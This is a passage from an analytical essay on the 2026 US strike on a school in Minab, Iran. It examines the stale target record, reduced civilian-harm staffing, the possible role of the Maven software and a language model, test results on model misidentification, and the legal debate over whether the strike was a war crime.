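The missing step was to check the coordinates against a source other than the targeting database. Suppose only one in 200 old records of this kind wrongly lists a civilian building as a military target, a recent image would reveal four out of five of these errors, and a mistaken strike would kill 150 people. Each check would then save an average of 0.6 lives (1/200 × 0.8 × 150). These inputs are guesses, but even if the error rate were ten times lower, spending half an hour on each building would still seem feasible when the site is fixed and the attacker chose when to start the war.

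A database with the correct label would have prevented the failure at this stage. A better model could have prevented it only with access to other information, such as recent images or the school's website. More people could also have prevented it by checking the site with a web browser.

### The civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon had civilian-harm teams, whose job was to consider civilians near targets. According to Torpey, their staffing across the department had fallen by about 90% over recent years, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

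US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. At half an hour each, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, which is ten 50-hour weeks for one person or one week for ten people. One person therefore had to pick a small sample to check, and nothing in the record marked Minab as doubtful.

The old team might not have saved the school. Its members might have spent their time on power stations and bridges, or used the same database as everyone else. But they had a reason to ask who else might be at the site, which targeting staff apparently did not ask. Extra staff were probably more likely to fix this than any other failure at Minab, and they would have cost very little compared with a war fought with cruise missiles.

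### 28 February

Accounts of the strike differ on the time, the number of missiles and the number of dead. Just Security puts the strike between 10:00 and 10:45 a.m. local time. Airwars' sources point to a later time. A teacher who survived said the first missile landed at about 11:16, an Iranian newspaper gave 11:20, and the New York Times found that the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. The later time seems more likely because the teacher was there and her account fits the timing of the posts.

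Airwars records "at least two" missiles, and most of the survivors it cites describe two. Iran's education ministry and the Los Angeles Times reported three, and Just Security uses that number. Just Security says only that the third landed "close by", so it may have hit elsewhere in the compound. No public evidence seems to settle the matter.

The interval between the missiles matters more than their number because it determines whether anyone could have seen the damage from the first and stopped the second. In Just Security's account, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room after the first explosion and phoned their parents, and the second missile then hit that room. If there was time for phone calls, there might have been time to stop the second missile. But the teacher said that less than a minute separated the two, and an 11-year-old survivor said a few seconds. Many of the calls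 may have come before the first explosion, because the school had already announced that it was closing after the war began. Parents told reporters that the strike followed within about half an hour of that announcement. If the survivors' timing is right, planners had almost certainly assigned the missiles together and could not realistically have reassessed the target between them.

Any final check of the building therefore had to happen before the first impact. In 1999 NATO could send a slower aircraft to inspect the Yugoslav convoy, but a cruise missile has no crew to notice a football pitch. The usual review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike might have caught the error, but Bloomberg's sources said that the pace of the opening assault had reduced the time for further confirmation. More reviewers or fewer first-day targets would have left more time for each check. The classrooms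 would presumably have been empty at night, although the commander would have had to weigh any loss of surprise at the base from striking then.

The death toll has changed several times. Early reports gave 165, 168 or 175. In April the local prosecutor revised the toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. Airwars, which includes people only if it can find a source independent of the government, has named 157, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Boys studied on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. By the prosecutor's count, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

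### What part AI played

Reed Albergotti's article in Semafor concluded that humans, not AI, were to blame. Just Security's March analysis notes that officials thought an AI-assisted mapping system was unlikely to have caused the error. In September, Bloomberg's sources gave the software a larger role, saying that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and that some users expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this.

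A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts also said that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

These accounts all start from a record that was wrong before Maven received it, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. Palantir may be right that the software worked as designed, but if officers skipped a check because they thought Maven had done it, the software's presence still contributed to the failure. The officers thought the software checked for stale records and Palantir thought the military did, so it is possible that neither checked.

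The strike could have happened without Maven, since Belgrade shows that old records and human haste are enough. Maven probably changed how many targets staff could process and how long they spent on each. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but carried it into decisions very quickly and left fewer opportunities to verify it. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though it relies on unnamed officials for what Maven did.

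#### Is there evidence of a language-model error?

No public evidence shows that a language model made an error in the Minab strike. The reports describe over-reliance on Maven as a whole, and nobody has published any output about the site from Claude, the language model Maven was using at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web. The site had also been mislabeled years before Maven began using language models.

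The model may still have contributed by condensing the DIA's record into a sentence such as "the site is an IRGC facility". That would be one of the five errors described earlier, an old fact given as current. An officer copying from the database could have produced the same sentence, and an investigator could tell the two apart only from the logs, including the prompts, the outputs, the documents the model had retrieved and the version in use. More than 120 House Democrats asked Hegseth in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site. The Pentagon has not answered publicly, citing the continuing investigation.

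The evidence of a chatbot's role in an error is stronger in another case from the same region. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot wrongly stated that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and US forces nearly boarded the ship. Reporters could identify the false statement and say that a chatbot had produced it. In the Minab case, the false statement is also known, but it came from a government database.

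#### Would a better model have helped?

IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* (2026) reports on the one relevant test. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, ran a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, through simulated targeting trials. The model marked an Iranian primary school as a military target in 69% to 72% of the trials.

That range is strong evidence against assuming that a newer model would have caught the error by itself. It comes from one scenario, so it doesn't show how often models misidentify schools in general. How to interpret it also depends on what was in the folder. A model that marks the school as military when the only document is an old military record has failed to account for the record's age. Making the same mistake with a picture of the playground in the folder is a much worse failure.

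The test doesn't show what happened in February either, because it used a later model. In a simple and useful follow-up, testers could give a model the old record alone, then add the 2018 image, the 2019 remark and the school's web page one at a time to see when the answer changes. If the 2019 remark alone were enough to change it, the best remedy would be to link the two systems. If the model still selected the school when given all four documents, better data would not be enough.

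### Was the strike a war crime?

Legal writers in March and April relied on reports of a preliminary military inquiry. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings in September, and lawyers have been arguing about them since.

#### The assessments in March and April

Just Security's analysis separates three questions, the first of which is whether the strike broke the law of war. It found a likely breach of the duty to take precautions, because an attack on a fixed building in accessible airspace, based on data that was years out of date, is "difficult to reconcile" with doing everything feasible. It treats the attack on a civilian object as a second violation, although American practice allows for a reasonable belief held in good faith. William Boothby reached a similar view in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), writing that the attack appears to have breached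 the rules against directing attacks at civilians and civilian objects.

The second question was whether the strike was a war crime, which Just Security doubted. It applied the International Criminal Court's treaty, the Rome Statute, which the United States has not joined. Under the statute, attacking civilian objects is a crime only if done with intent and knowledge, and nobody in the chain appeared to have known that the building was a school. Boothby also thinks the crime requires an intentional attack on civilians with the necessary knowledge.

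On the third question, individual responsibility, Just Security thought a commander could be liable only if they knew of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it. It considered this unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders about the label. It suggested a lesser charge, dereliction of duty under Article 92 of the American military code, which covers negligent failures.

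To bring that charge, a prosecutor would have to tie the failure to a particular person, and in the Minab case many people handled the work. Article 92 also applies only to uniformed personnel, so it would not cover the person who should have updated the record if that person was a civilian DIA employee or a contractor.

The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) opened with the question of whether calling the strike a mistake rules out criminal responsibility for commanders. In April, Kumar (2026) argued in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the strike may still be a crime if recklessness led to it.

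#### The UN mission

The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its conclusion that the United States acted "wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". The mission held that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. It also rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had gone astray. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News text published by Global Issues, adds that the mission regarded the school as clearly identifiable.

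The mission and Just Security disagree less about the facts than about the mental state that a war crime requires. Additional Protocol I makes certain attacks war crimes if someone commits them "wilfully", which, according to the Red Cross's 1987 commentary, includes recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute's general rule requires intent and knowledge. A commander who knew of a serious risk and went ahead could be guilty under the Protocol, on that reading, but not under the Rome Statute.

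The mission's case has two weak points. The first is its evidence of awareness. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), the mission's chair, Sara Hossain, said its report drew on 73 witnesses, satellite images and other material, but that investigators had no access to Iran. Much of that evidence concerned the Iranian government's killing of protesters. Shalev reports that the mission also wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission could establish from outside Iran that the building looked like a school, but it is much harder to establish from there what a particular American officer knew. The finding of awareness is also about "the US", while a criminal court would need a defendant.

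The second problem is the choice of crime. An indiscriminate attack is, roughly, one that the attacker does not direct at a specific military objective, and the usual examples are firing unguided rockets or shelling a whole district. The mission found that the United States had aimed precise missiles at a particular building. One could argue that an attacker who never verified the building had not really directed the attack at a military objective, but this stretches the ordinary meaning of "indiscriminate".

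Specialists were not fully persuaded. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have argued its case more fully. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) criticized the mission's analysis more bluntly. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, addressed whether there was a violation and left accountability to a second article. That division is sensible because the evidence on the violation is much firmer than the evidence on accountability. "Reasonable grounds" is also a low standard. The International Criminal Court uses it for arrest warrants but requires proof beyond reasonable doubt for a conviction.

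#### What the later reports change

Just Security published its article before the reports about the 2019 remark, the ignored warnings and the over-reliance on Maven came out. Those reports do not all support the same conclusion.

The 2019 remark strengthens the case that the United States failed to take feasible precautions, because the correct information was already in the American intelligence system and finding it required no new drone flight or informant. But the remark does little to prove recklessness, because the planners apparently never saw it and so could not have consciously disregarded it.

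The ignored warnings could matter more. If someone told a commander that this site might be a school, and the commander struck it without checking, that would meet the condition Just Security thought was missing. A general warning that old intelligence needed rechecking is harder to assess. Suppose an officer warned that about one old record in 100 was probably wrong. That is a 1% risk for any one building, which many lawyers would hesitate to call substantial, but across a list of 1,000 such targets it means about ten mistaken strikes, and almost certainly at least one. A commander who approves the whole list accepts the risk for the whole list, so it seems wrong to judge that decision only by the risk for each building. Either risk is also harder to justify because rechecking takes little effort.

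Over-relying on Maven may help the officers defend themselves against the more serious charge. An officer who sincerely believed that the software screened out stale records did not knowingly risk acting on one. The natural charge would then be negligence, because a targeting officer should find out what a tool checks before relying on it.

The planners probably believed honestly that the school was a military objective, but that belief also needed a reasonable basis. The team in Kabul in 2021 had hours to act and feared another bombing at the airport. At Minab, the building could not move, and the attackers had decided when to begin. Without Maven's recommendation, the known case for the school being a military objective is a label from before 2017. On the public evidence, the identification falls short of reasonable certainty, whether or not anyone committed a crime.

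### Changes to Maven since the strike

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features "re-review underlying intelligence" for anything that would disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies.

Some users had wrongly thought Maven had this function before the war, and it is clearly worth having. Software should be able to detect the conflict between a school's web page and a military label, and a person can check such a warning in a few minutes. Finding "some anomalies" shows that the features can detect errors, but not how many they miss or how many false alarms they raise. Passing a test on the Minab file would prove little, because the developers presumably had that case in mind when they built the features.

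The features also cannot compare a record with information they do not receive. If the 2019 remark were still in a separate system, a re-review of the intelligence inside Maven would find no conflict. It would also find none if a building had changed hands and nobody had reported it. For such sites, the software would need to flag that recent evidence is missing, which is a different task from spotting contradictions.

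The features could also make over-reliance worse. Officers who trusted Maven to find stale records before the strike were mistaken, but now they would be partly right, and that makes their trust harder to correct with training. An officer who has seen the system catch three bad targets will find it natural to assume that a fourth target with no warning is sound. Central Command could reduce this risk by telling its staff the measured catch rate and by showing the date of the last real observation next to every target, whether or not the software has raised a warning.

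Finally, a warning only helps if someone has the time to investigate it and the authority to delay the strike. Torpey describes changes to the software but mentions no new staff or longer deadlines. If the features flagged 5% of 1,000 targets on the war's first day, there would be 50 cases to resolve. At two hours each, the one person left on Central Command's civilian-harm team would need 100 hours, or about four days of nonstop work.
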